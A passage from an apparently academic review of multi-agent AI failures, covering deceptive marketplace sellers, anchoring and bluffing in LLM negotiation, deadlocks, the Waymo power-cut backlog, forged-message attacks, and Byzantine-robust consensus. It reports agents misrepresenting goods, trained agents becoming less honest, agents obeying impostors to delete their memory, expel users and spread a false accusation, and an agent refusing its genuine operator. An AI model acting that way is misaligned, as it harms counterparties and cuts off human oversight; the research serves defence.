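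The tested agents had ordinary instructions to trade honestly, the same instructions plus sales targets and deadlines, or added instructions to exploit other traders. The table shows the share of agreed sales that both sides confirmed as completed even though the item was unavailable or the seller had overstated its condition.

| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
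| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

Overall, the share rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The first figure is how often sales went wrong without anyone trying to cheat. Under ordinary instructions, the agents rarely overstated an item's condition. More often, they tried to promise one item to several buyers, and all five models did this at least occasionally. The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the seller has to keep track. Adding targets and deadlines raised the number of attempted double promises from 71 to 107, although the instructions didn't ask for dishonesty.

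Buyers also take an accepted offer as a sign that they can stop looking. A seller that loses track of its stock may accept an offer it can't fulfill, which can mislead a buyer as effectively as a lie.

Most of this did not show up in the platform's own statistics, which recorded 86% of agreed deals as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% when the tested agents were told to exploit others. The cheating also raised average weekly earnings per tested agent from $20 to $33, mostly through sales of items the sellers had never held.

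Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that any buyer who inspected an item before confirming would notice the problem and refuse it. Average earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others, so cheating earned only $0.53 more. This assumes perfect inspections, and goods sent by post had no inspection step. Still, it suggests that checking the item protects buyers better than judging a seller's honesty from its messages.

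### The pull of the first number

A number that has little to do with what the goods are worth may also sway a negotiator. Suppose a seller asks $40,000 for a car, a buyer offers $30,000, and they meet in the middle at $35,000. If the seller had opened at $44,000, they would have met at $37,000, although the car and both sides' preferences are the same. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial number anchoring.

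*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and warranty. Each agent had private, randomly chosen weights for the importance of each term. The final price closely followed the first proposed price and had little to do with the weight either side gave to price. Cosentino and colleagues ran the experiments with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025.

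When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the seller's score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. On this scale, 0 is the worst acceptable deal and 1 is the ideal one. The seller's written reasoning showed that it often understood what the buyer wanted, but it tended to give the buyer those things without asking for anything in return. Requiring both agents to state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient.

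An attacker might exploit anchoring by supplying the first number, such as a false "recent sale price" on a web page that both agents read. Cosentino and colleagues didn't test this. In their experiment the agents chose their own opening prices, so the link between opening and final prices is a correlation. An outside number might also have less influence than an actual offer.

### Believing a lie without paying for it

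*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how honest and how credulous agents are when they haggle over groceries. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest, so a deal was always worth making. In some games, one agent knew both limits while the other knew only its own and a likely range for its opponent's. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

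A language model with access to both limits rated the conversations from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 meant outright lies and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3, which indicates misleading statements. On the credulity scale, 2 meant weighing claims critically. The uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7, so they were slightly too trusting.

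With all five models, the uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the gains, whether it was the buyer or the seller. Economic theory predicts instead that the informed side should get most of the gains, and one might expect lies and credulity to increase its advantage. Because the uninformed side still did better, a high credulity score is weak evidence of harm. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious offer and the informed agent moved towards it, which is another case of anchoring.

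Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for its share of the gains. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gains, and a trained seller by 35% to 47%. The trained models' honesty scores fell, although they were not explicitly rewarded for deception. One trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

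When a single model learned to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the total available. In the example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, training made the model's offers more extreme but left its messages as bland as before.

### Begging, insults and refusal

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how buyers cope with difficult sellers. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products for as little as possible. For a budget $B$, a seller's cost $C$ and a final price $P$, the reward was

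$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|},$$

so a buyer that pays the seller's cost scores 1 and a buyer that spends its whole budget scores 0. Ending without a deal also scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores -1.

The researchers then told the sellers to beg desperately for a higher price, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer. The table shows the average rewards.

| Seller's behaviour | Trained 30B buyer | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning |
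|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | -0.02 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | -0.16 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | -0.37 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer did best in every case, but it hadn't learned to resist these tactics in particular, since it trained only against an ordinary seller. Begging and insults lowered its performance about as much as they lowered GPT-5.4's, but it started from a much higher level. Training seems to have made it a tougher bargainer in general.

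Liu and colleagues attribute the other models' vulnerability to begging to excessive empathy. The GPT-5.4 results don't support this, because begging lowered its reward by only 0.02. Insults and stubbornness did far more damage.

The trained buyer's toughness came partly from bluffing. With a budget of $56 for a beauty product, it opened at $10 and later offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. Such tactics work less well on stronger opponents. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer still earned more than a GPT-5.4 buyer did, but it reached a deal in only 75% of cases, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

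### Hard bargaining, manipulation and shared losses

Making a low opening offer, refusing to concede and keeping one's limit private are ordinary hard bargaining. These tactics put pressure on the other side but leave it with accurate information about the goods and the market. Manipulation gives the other side false information about these things, or interferes with information that the manipulator has no right to change. On this view, issuing a fake award or selling goods one doesn't own is manipulation, and so is secretly reordering a rival's price data, even if every number stays correct.

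Bluffs about one's own limit are harder to classify. "I can go no higher" was false, but experienced negotiators expect such statements and discount them. An agent that takes them literally is vulnerable to a practice that many people would consider normal. That is a reason to train the agent better rather than to treat every bluff as an attack.

A separate question is who loses. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, make this precise for deals that cover more than price. If the buyer values the product at $V$, it costs the seller $C$, the price is $p$, and the other terms are worth $b$ to the buyer and $s$ to the seller, then the combined gain is

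$$(V - p + b) + (p - C + s) = V - C + b + s.$$

A manipulated price by itself only moves money between the buyer and seller, because the price cancels out of their combined gain. Changing the other terms can change that total. Suppose next-day delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4. If a false notice convinces both agents that no courier is available, the buyer and seller lose $6 they could have shared. If manipulation stops the agents from making a worthwhile deal, the whole gain is lost.

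Agents miss many of these gains even without an attacker. On a test by Liu, Gu and colleagues that mainly rewards large combined gains, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. A poor deal is therefore a sign of manipulation only if the same agents do better on clean inputs.

The spoofed bid in the robot auction delays the job and benefits nobody. The false comment about weakening demand, by contrast, would in the short run be almost entirely a transfer from the firms to their customers. If both Gemma-2 9B firms charged the same price, an index of -3.838 would correspond to a price of about $0.57 for a product that costs them $1.00. By Lee and Park's formula for customers' benefit, customers would gain about 0.85 per round, while the two firms together would lose about 0.84. Customers would lose out later if one firm went bankrupt and the other raised its price.

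## Deadlock, overload and loss of trust

A false bid or a planted comment does harm by making at least one agent believe something untrue, but a team can also fail when its agents' beliefs are accurate and it hasn't settled on a wrong answer. The agents may all wait for one another, ask for more help than anyone can give, or refuse genuine messages. Attackers can trigger these failures, which also happen by accident.

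### Waiting in a circle

Suppose three agents approve payments to suppliers. One checks the invoice, one the budget and one the supplier's identity. Each normally reports as soon as it finishes. If anything seems unusual, the invoice agent waits for the budget agent's report before sending its own, the budget agent waits for the identity agent's report, and the identity agent waits for the invoice agent's.

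One day, all three agents receive a notice about attempted fraud. They finish their checks and find nothing wrong. But each correctly believes that its colleague hasn't reported yet, so they all keep waiting and no payment goes out. Engineers call this a deadlock, and it can happen even if the notice is true.

If the supplier agent had missed the notice, it would have reported at once, and its report would have released the budget agent and then the invoice agent. An attacker therefore has to make every agent in the circle wait, as HAM3's blocking attack tried to do, or suppress a report that the others need.

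A time limit would end the wait, but if all three agents give up after five minutes, they all report without the extra confirmation and the rule has only caused a delay. Choosing one agent that always reports without waiting works better, because the other two still get their confirmations and no circle of waiting agents can form.

### Deadlock without an attacker

Language-model agents can form such circles on their own. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this in *DPBench* with the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about computer programs that share resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs the forks on both sides to eat but can pick up only one at a time. If all five pick up their left fork at once, no fork is free and nobody can eat.

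The table shows how often the group deadlocked in 20 or 30 runs per model. A run also counted as a deadlock if the agents hadn't all eaten enough after 30 steps.

| Model | All agents act at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

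Random choices probably did best because they rarely coincide, whereas agents that share a model and instructions tend to make the same choice at the same moment. Claude Opus 4.5's agents had a different problem when they took turns. In the failed runs, they held on to their forks until time ran out and spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's agents in successful runs.

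Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version, even-numbered agents reached for their right fork first and odd-numbered agents for their left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one who gets no fork leaves others free, so somebody can eat. The group didn't deadlock in any of 20 runs. Three rounds of discussion before each move worked equally well, but with a single round the group still deadlocked in 87% of runs, perhaps because the agents announced their plans without time to adjust them. An attacker who blocked the later rounds might bring the deadlocks back, though nobody tested this.

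GPT-5.2 deadlocked much less often than Gemini under identical rules, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the rules around the agents, rather than the model's capability, determine the outcome. They also tested the new rules and extra discussion only on Gemini, which had the most deadlocks to prevent. Gemini's deadlock rate also depended on group size, falling from 90% with five agents to 10% with ten.

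### When requests arrive faster than answers

Suppose a robotaxi company's operators can answer 30 requests for help per minute, and its cars normally send 20. If an unusual scene raises demand to 100, the backlog grows by 70 per minute and reaches 700 after ten minutes. A car that asks for help at that point waits about 23 minutes (700 / 30).

When the scene returns to normal, the operators can answer only ten more requests per minute than they receive, so they need another 70 minutes to clear the backlog. The unusual scene lasts ten minutes but causes 80 minutes of disruption, even though every request was justified.

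The damage depends on whether requests arrive faster than the operators can handle them. If requests arrive steadily at 29 per minute, the operators keep up, but at 31 the backlog keeps growing. An attacker therefore gains little from confusing a few cars and would need to make many of them send requests at once.

A real backlog would grow more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If the 100 requests per minute come from 800 moving cars, each car sends one about every eight minutes. The backlog would level off when 560 cars, or 70% of them, are waiting, because the 240 still moving would then send 30 requests per minute.

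### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. The disruption was an accident, and nobody had tampered with what the cars observed.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose sharply, a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

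Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes and that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. An emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of them at the substation.

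The timing fits the overload explanation. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars coped well early in the power cut, but that their requests increasingly overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. Waymo also says the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, as one would expect if overload begins only above a certain number of requests.

A proper test would need the number of requests and answers per minute, which Waymo's public explanation doesn't include. At the hearing, the company also declined to say how many operators it has for each car in service or how long the stalled cars blocked traffic. The manager said Waymo can add operators as demand rises. If so, it didn't add enough in time, or the operators weren't the only bottleneck. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others.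 An overload can therefore turn into a deadlock, because a car that gets its answer may still be unable to move until another car moves.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operators. In the invented example, the company would need more than three times its usual capacity to keep up.

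Waymo's main change was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Cutting requests by 70% would also have prevented the backlog in the example. But with fewer requests, people check fewer crossings and miss some where the car is wrong.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that robotaxis blocked the city's traffic again in November 2026, this time on flooded streets. The cars couldn't get through the water, so more operators might not have helped.

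### Automated traders and a false news post

Many agents can also react at once to the same false message. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama (Reuters, *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet*, 2013). The Week reported that the S&P 500 share index fell by 0.9%, briefly wiping out $136 billion. The market recovered within minutes.

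It is less clear how much of the fall automated traders caused. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* cites a Wall Street Journal report that programs scanning the news had treated the post as true. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, disagreed in Fortune (2013). Trading programs usually respond within milliseconds, but the first high-frequency traders reacted about 15 seconds after the post. Hunsader concluded that people probably traded first and that programs then joined the selling.

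If Hunsader is right, many of the programs only had to detect that prices were falling, which was true, and didn't need any information about the White House. Hunsader also said that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. A firm that stops trading when it doesn't understand the market protects itself, but if many firms stop together, the remaining sellers find fewer buyers and prices fall further.

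Both explanations are inferences, and neither identifies which programs sold or why. The programs were also much simpler than today's language-model agents, so the case is weak evidence of how those agents would trade.

### Shared information that drifts apart

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three agents that controlled lights, switches and other devices in a home. The coordinating agent used Claude Opus 4.6, an agent on a phone used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a third agent, which passed commands to the devices, used GPT-5.2. The agents exchanged messages through MQTT, a system that many connected devices use.

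The agents had no shared files, so they sent one another full copies of their task descriptions. These copies diverged within minutes. In one case, an agent took part in an experiment through MQTT while its separate session on Telegram, a messaging app, had no record of it.

Suppose two agents share a plan to heat a room to 20 degrees at 6 pm. One changes the time to 7 pm at a resident's request, and the other lowers the temperature to 18 degrees to save energy. Each has recorded its own change correctly, but they no longer have the same plan. An attacker could keep the plans different by delaying the agents' messages, without writing a false one.

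Zhan and colleagues responded by keeping one official copy in Git, a programming tool that records who made each change to a file and flags changes that conflict.

### Forged messages and a rejected operator

Zhan et al. also sent forged messages to test the home's security. The MQTT system accepted messages with a false sender or no sender, and replayed old messages. After a series of these tests, the coordinating agent began to treat every message on the channel as a possible attack and refused genuine commands from its operator. The researchers had to use Telegram to restore its trust.

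The agent was right that the channel carried forged messages, and it had no reliable way to tell which were genuine. Refusing them all was safer than obeying them all, but it let anyone who could post on the channel cut off the operator.

An attacker might want an agent to reject genuine messages. Suppose an operator sends ten commands a day to an agent that controls a building's doors, and an attacker adds 90 crude forgeries. Only one message in ten is now genuine, so an agent that judges the channel as a whole has good reason to reject everything. The attacker doesn't need the agent to believe any of the forgeries, and obvious ones may work best. This becomes dangerous if the operator has to lock the doors in an emergency and the agent rejects the command.

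Zhan and colleagues argue that this weakness is specific to language-model agents, because an ordinary program wouldn't decide to distrust a channel based on the content of its messages. But Liu, Wang and colleagues misled an ordinary program in a similar way, making a vehicle defence distrust honest vehicles by creating disagreements between their reports. Zhan and colleagues observed the agent's refusal only once, in one home, and had no comparison run without forged messages.

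### Too much and too little suspicion

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe more failures of trust in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a group of agents that had their own email accounts and could talk on Discord. The agents used OpenClaw and ran on either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers wanted to establish which failures were possible, so they didn't estimate how often each occurs.

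In one test, a researcher emailed two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents recognised the trick, but they checked by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. They then treated each other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered. An owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain their trust, whereas Zhan and colleagues still had Telegram.

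Agents can also pass suspicion to each other. One of these two agents warned the other that a researcher was making the same pattern of requests to both of them to learn about their files. The second agent had been complying but agreed to stop. The warning was justified, but an attacker could exploit the same habit to turn a group against an honest user. In a later test, a researcher posing as another agent's owner made up an accusation against a named person, and that agent emailed it to all its contacts.

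An agent can also lose a justified suspicion when a conversation moves to a new channel. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 refused a researcher who had changed their Discord name to the owner's, because the researcher's account number had not changed. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent had no record there of the earlier attempt and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then followed an instruction to delete the files that held its memory and settings.

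Another researcher persuaded the same agent to help write a "constitution" for the Discord group and kept the ability to edit it, which gave the researcher lasting control over the agent. The researcher later added new rules, and the agent followed them by removing people from the group and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the constitution to another agent without being asked.

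Two agents can also waste resources when neither holds a false belief. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that language models process. This is a small amount, less than 7,000 a day, but the instruction included no stopping condition. One agent set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely.

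### Telling induced failures from spontaneous ones

The nine-day exchange was a deliberate follow-up to an earlier incident. Two agents had seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been intervening every few messages to keep them talking. The owner could have seen this in a complete log of the agents' inputs.

But researchers can't tell from a log what the agents would have done without a manipulated input, so they still need clean runs for comparison. Clean runs matter especially for deadlocks, which can be common anyway. The five Gemini agents deadlocked in 90% of runs without an attack, so 95 deadlocks in 100 runs with an attack would be weak evidence that the attack had an effect. The same result would be much stronger evidence if the agents took turns, because they normally don't deadlock then.

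Small tests can also mislead. Suppose a team deadlocks in 5 of 20 clean runs and 10 of 20 manipulated ones. The attack seems to raise the deadlock rate by 25 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about -4 to 54, so the attack may have had no effect. With 100 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval would be about 12 to 38.

The comparison should also include a harmless version of the manipulation. To test whether forged messages make agents distrust genuine commands, researchers could send forgeries to one group of agents, the same number of extra genuine messages to a second, and nothing extra to a third. The operator would then send every agent the same command. If only the agents that received forgeries refused it, the forgeries would be the likely cause. If the agents that received extra genuine messages refused it just as often, the volume of messages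 would be a better explanation.

Waymo could simulate the San Francisco power cut using the recorded requests and different numbers of operators. If the stoppages disappeared once there were enough operators, the overload explanation would be much stronger, but if the cars still blocked one another, gridlock would explain more of what happened.

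## Agreement rules that tolerate false reports

An agent that can't tell forged messages from genuine ones can combine them by a rule that gives an acceptable result as long as no more than a certain number are false. Computer scientists worked out such rules long before language models existed and proved many of them correct. Each proof assumes a limit on the number of agents sending false messages, and some also require a suitable communication graph.

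### Why three participants can't tolerate one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates the basic difficulty with a story about an army. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Some participants, including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. In a computer system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants might be the programs that use its readings.

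Without signatures on the messages, three participants can't meet both requirements if one of them is a traitor:

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 falsely tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, and so attacks again.
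3. Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack. A loyal commander and a lying Lieutenant 1 would have produced the same messages, so Lieutenant 2 retreats.

The two loyal lieutenants now do different things.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order on to the other two and then follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one. If the commander sends three different orders, all three lieutenants get the same three versions, so they can use the same default.

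In general, tolerating $f$ liars takes at least $3f+1$ participants. If $3f$ were enough, three generals could agree despite one traitor by each simulating a third of the participants, since the traitor would control only $f$ of them. But three generals can't solve that problem. Lamport and colleagues also proved that approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard.

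The method needs more rounds and many more messages as the number of liars grows, because the participants have to pass on reports of reports. It takes $f+1$ rounds, and the last round alone needs 6 messages with four participants and one liar, and 3,024 with ten participants and three liars. The method also assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. An attacker who tampers with the channel breaks these assumptions, so a participant with a compromised connection has to count as one of the $f$ liars.

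### What signatures change

The three-participant argument depends on Lieutenant 2 being able to misreport the commander's order. If the commander signs each order and nobody can forge the signature, a lieutenant can only pass on what the commander sent. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants discover this when they compare them, and both can then apply the same default. With signatures, the loyal lieutenants can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

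A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but a compromised agent can sign a false reading as easily as a true one. Suppose seven agents each sign and share a sensor reading, then take a majority vote. Signatures ensure that all honest agents vote on the same seven readings, but if four of those readings are false, the vote can still give the wrong result. An attacker can also replay an old signed message, which was possible in the smart-home system that Zhan and colleagues tested. To guard against replay, Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering messages so that no two are identical.

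### Averages that discard extreme reports

The generals need to agree on an exact order, but many teams only have to settle on a value, such as a speed or a meeting point. Agents can do this with little computation by repeatedly averaging their values, but one agent that never changes its value can pull all the others towards it. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analysed a version called W-MSR, in which agents discard extreme reports before averaging.

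The designer chooses a number $F$, the most liars that any agent should have to tolerate among its neighbours. In each round, an agent looks at the reports above its own value and discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the lowest reports below its own value. It then averages what is left:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j \in J_i \setminus R_i} w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

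Here $J_i$ is the set containing agent $i$ and its neighbours, $R_i$ is the set of agents whose reports agent $i$ discarded, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1.

When three honest agents start at 0 and an attacker always reports 100, each honest agent receives 0, 0 and 100. With $F = 1$, it discards the 100 and averages the two remaining zeros with its own, so it stays at 0 throughout the discussion.

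The choice of $F$ matters. If a second attacker also reports 100, each honest agent discards one 100 and keeps the other. Its next value is $(3x+100)/4$, the same drift that one attacker causes without a defence.

Even with few enough liars, W-MSR guarantees only that the honest agents stay within the range of their own starting values. Suppose the honest agents start at 0, 10 and 20, and the attacker always reports 20. With equal weights, they settle at about 15.8 rather than their own average of 10. The attacker has an effect only in the first round, when an honest agent also reports 20 and the other two can each discard only one of the two 20s. After that, every honest agent discards the attacker's report, but their values have already shifted upwards. Such a shift is harmless if the honest readings are close together, as they should be for several thermometers in one room, but the guarantee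 offers little protection if the readings differ widely.

### Which communication graphs work

Discarding reports can also stop honest agents from agreeing when there are no liars. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example with two groups. Suppose each group has four agents, and each agent is connected to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 100. With $F = 1$, every agent discards the only report it gets from the other group, so no agent ever changes its value. This happens even though the graph is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it in two would require removing four agents.

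Agreement depends on some agent having enough neighbours outside its own group. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. The example is only 1-robust. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that W-MSR works on any $(2F+1)$-robust graph if no honest agent has more than $F$ lying neighbours and each liar sends everyone the same value. An agent may discard $F$ reports from each end, so it needs at least $2F+1$ reports from outside its group to be sure of keeping one.

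If liars can tell different neighbours different things, the exact condition is that the honest agents alone form an $(F+1)$-robust graph. When all agents can reach one another, $m$ honest agents form a $\lceil m/2 \rceil$-robust graph. If $F$ of the $n$ agents are liars, the condition becomes $n \ge 3F+1$, the same bound as in the generals problem.

Checking whether a large existing graph is robust enough can take impractically long, so building a robust one is easier. A designer can start with a small $r$-robust graph and connect each new agent to at least $r$ existing agents.

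Proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments, including their own short argument about three generals, and refer them to a rigorous proof. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022), a computer-checked analysis of W-MSR, found imprecise wording in the original main theorem and several missing steps in its proof.

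### The median of several judges' scores

Trimming works on single numbers, which agents can sort. For lists of numbers, such as marks on several criteria, designers can use the geometric median. This is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the reports $A_1, \dots, A_n$:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert z - A_k \rVert.$$

For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With three reports of 0 and one of 100, the total distance from a point $z$ between them is $3z + (100 - z) = 100 + 2z$, which is smallest at 0. W-MSR reaches the same result, but the median takes a single calculation instead of many rounds and doesn't require choosing $F$.

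*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses the geometric median in a system called DecentLLMs. Worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents then mark every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system takes the geometric median of the marks for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The evaluators exchange marks through a broadcast method that stops a dishonest evaluator from sending different marks to different peers, so the system still has to solve a version of the generals problem before it can take a median.

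In one worked example, ten small Qwen3 and Gemma3 models answered a question, and eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, marked the answers. Dishonest evaluators gave full marks to one malicious answer and zero to all the others. DecentLLMs picked a correct answer when there were up to six dishonest evaluators, but picked the malicious one when there were seven.

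Seven out of 15 is still a minority. Jo and Park attribute the failure to exceeding the method's limit, but they also note that the method is weaker when honest evaluators' marks vary a lot. For example, suppose three honest evaluators and two liars mark an answer out of 20 on each of three criteria. The honest evaluators each find a different serious fault, so they mark it (0, 20, 20), (20, 0, 20) and (20, 20, 0). The liars both mark it (20, 20, 20). The geometric median is then (20, 20, 20), so the answer gets full marks even though most evaluators found a serious fault in it. The two liars determine the result because their marks are identical, while the honest evaluators' marks differ. If the system took the median of the evaluators' totals instead, the answer would get 40 out of 60.

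On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% and 50% for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's answer. But Jo and Park didn't run those two systems, so the comparison depends on their assumption that the leader would propose a middle-ranked answer that could still win enough votes. The evaluators also weren't very reliable. In the worked example, they ranked a wrong answer above two correct ones even without the liars' influence.

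### Deciding from many small samples

Trained agents often choose an action from many messages at once, so there may be no single number to trim. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, train an agent to act on a small random sample of its messages. Once deployed, the agent works out what it would do for every possible sample of that size and takes the most common action. ROBOSAC samples groups of vehicles for a similar reason, but it compares each group's result with the receiving vehicle's own view, whereas this method compares the samples only with one another.

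Suppose an agent receives nine messages and two are false. Of the 36 possible pairs of messages, 21 contain no false message, which is a majority. If the agent uses groups of three instead, only 35 of the 84 possible groups contain no false message, which is less than half.

For an agent that chooses from a list of actions, the guarantee depends on the vote. Write $M$ for the number of messages, $C$ for the number of false ones and $k$ for the sample size. False messages can affect at most

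$$\binom{M}{k} - \binom{M-C}{k}$$

votes, which is 36 − 21 = 15 in the example. If the winning action gets more than 15 votes, at least one clean pair must have voted for it. The agent therefore takes an action that it might also have taken on honest messages alone, however the attacker designed the false ones. If this holds at every step, the agent's total reward is no lower than the worst it could get from random pairs of honest messages.

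A majority of clean pairs isn't enough for this guarantee. If the 21 clean pairs split evenly between three good actions and all 15 affected pairs choose a harmful one, the harmful action wins with 15 votes to 7 for each good action. The agent can still tell that the guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires the winning action to have more than 15 votes.

When an action consists of continuous quantities, such as speed and steering angle, the agent takes the median of each quantity over all samples. If more than half the samples are clean, each median lies within the range that the clean samples recommend. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving at 45 mph when honest messages suggest 40 or 50. But a value within that range can still be unsafe. If some clean samples suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the range includes driving straight into it.

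With smaller samples, an agent can tolerate more false messages, but each vote uses less information. With samples of one message, the agent could tolerate four false messages out of nine, but each vote would rest on one teammate's report. Sun and colleagues used samples of two messages in two simulated tasks, one with nine agents collecting food and one with ten managing stock. With one or two false messages, agents earned about as much as they did without an attack, even when the attacker had learned to do as much damage as possible. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, they still did better than undefended agents. Retraining on attacked messages, the usual alternative, didn't help in these tasks because the attacker could replace whole messages instead of making small changes.

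This method can tolerate almost half the messages being false, while the generals can't tolerate a third, because it protects one agent's choice and doesn't make agents agree. In the two-target example, honest messages might support either firing at A or firing at B, so two protected agents could still choose different targets.

### Language-model agents that fail to agree

The generals result proves that a suitable procedure exists, but a group of language models may not find or follow it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a very easy task. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on any one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short explanation, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to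 stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, both from 2025. They reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs in which no agents sent false reports. A simple rule, such as "everyone adopts the lowest number", would have succeeded after one round.

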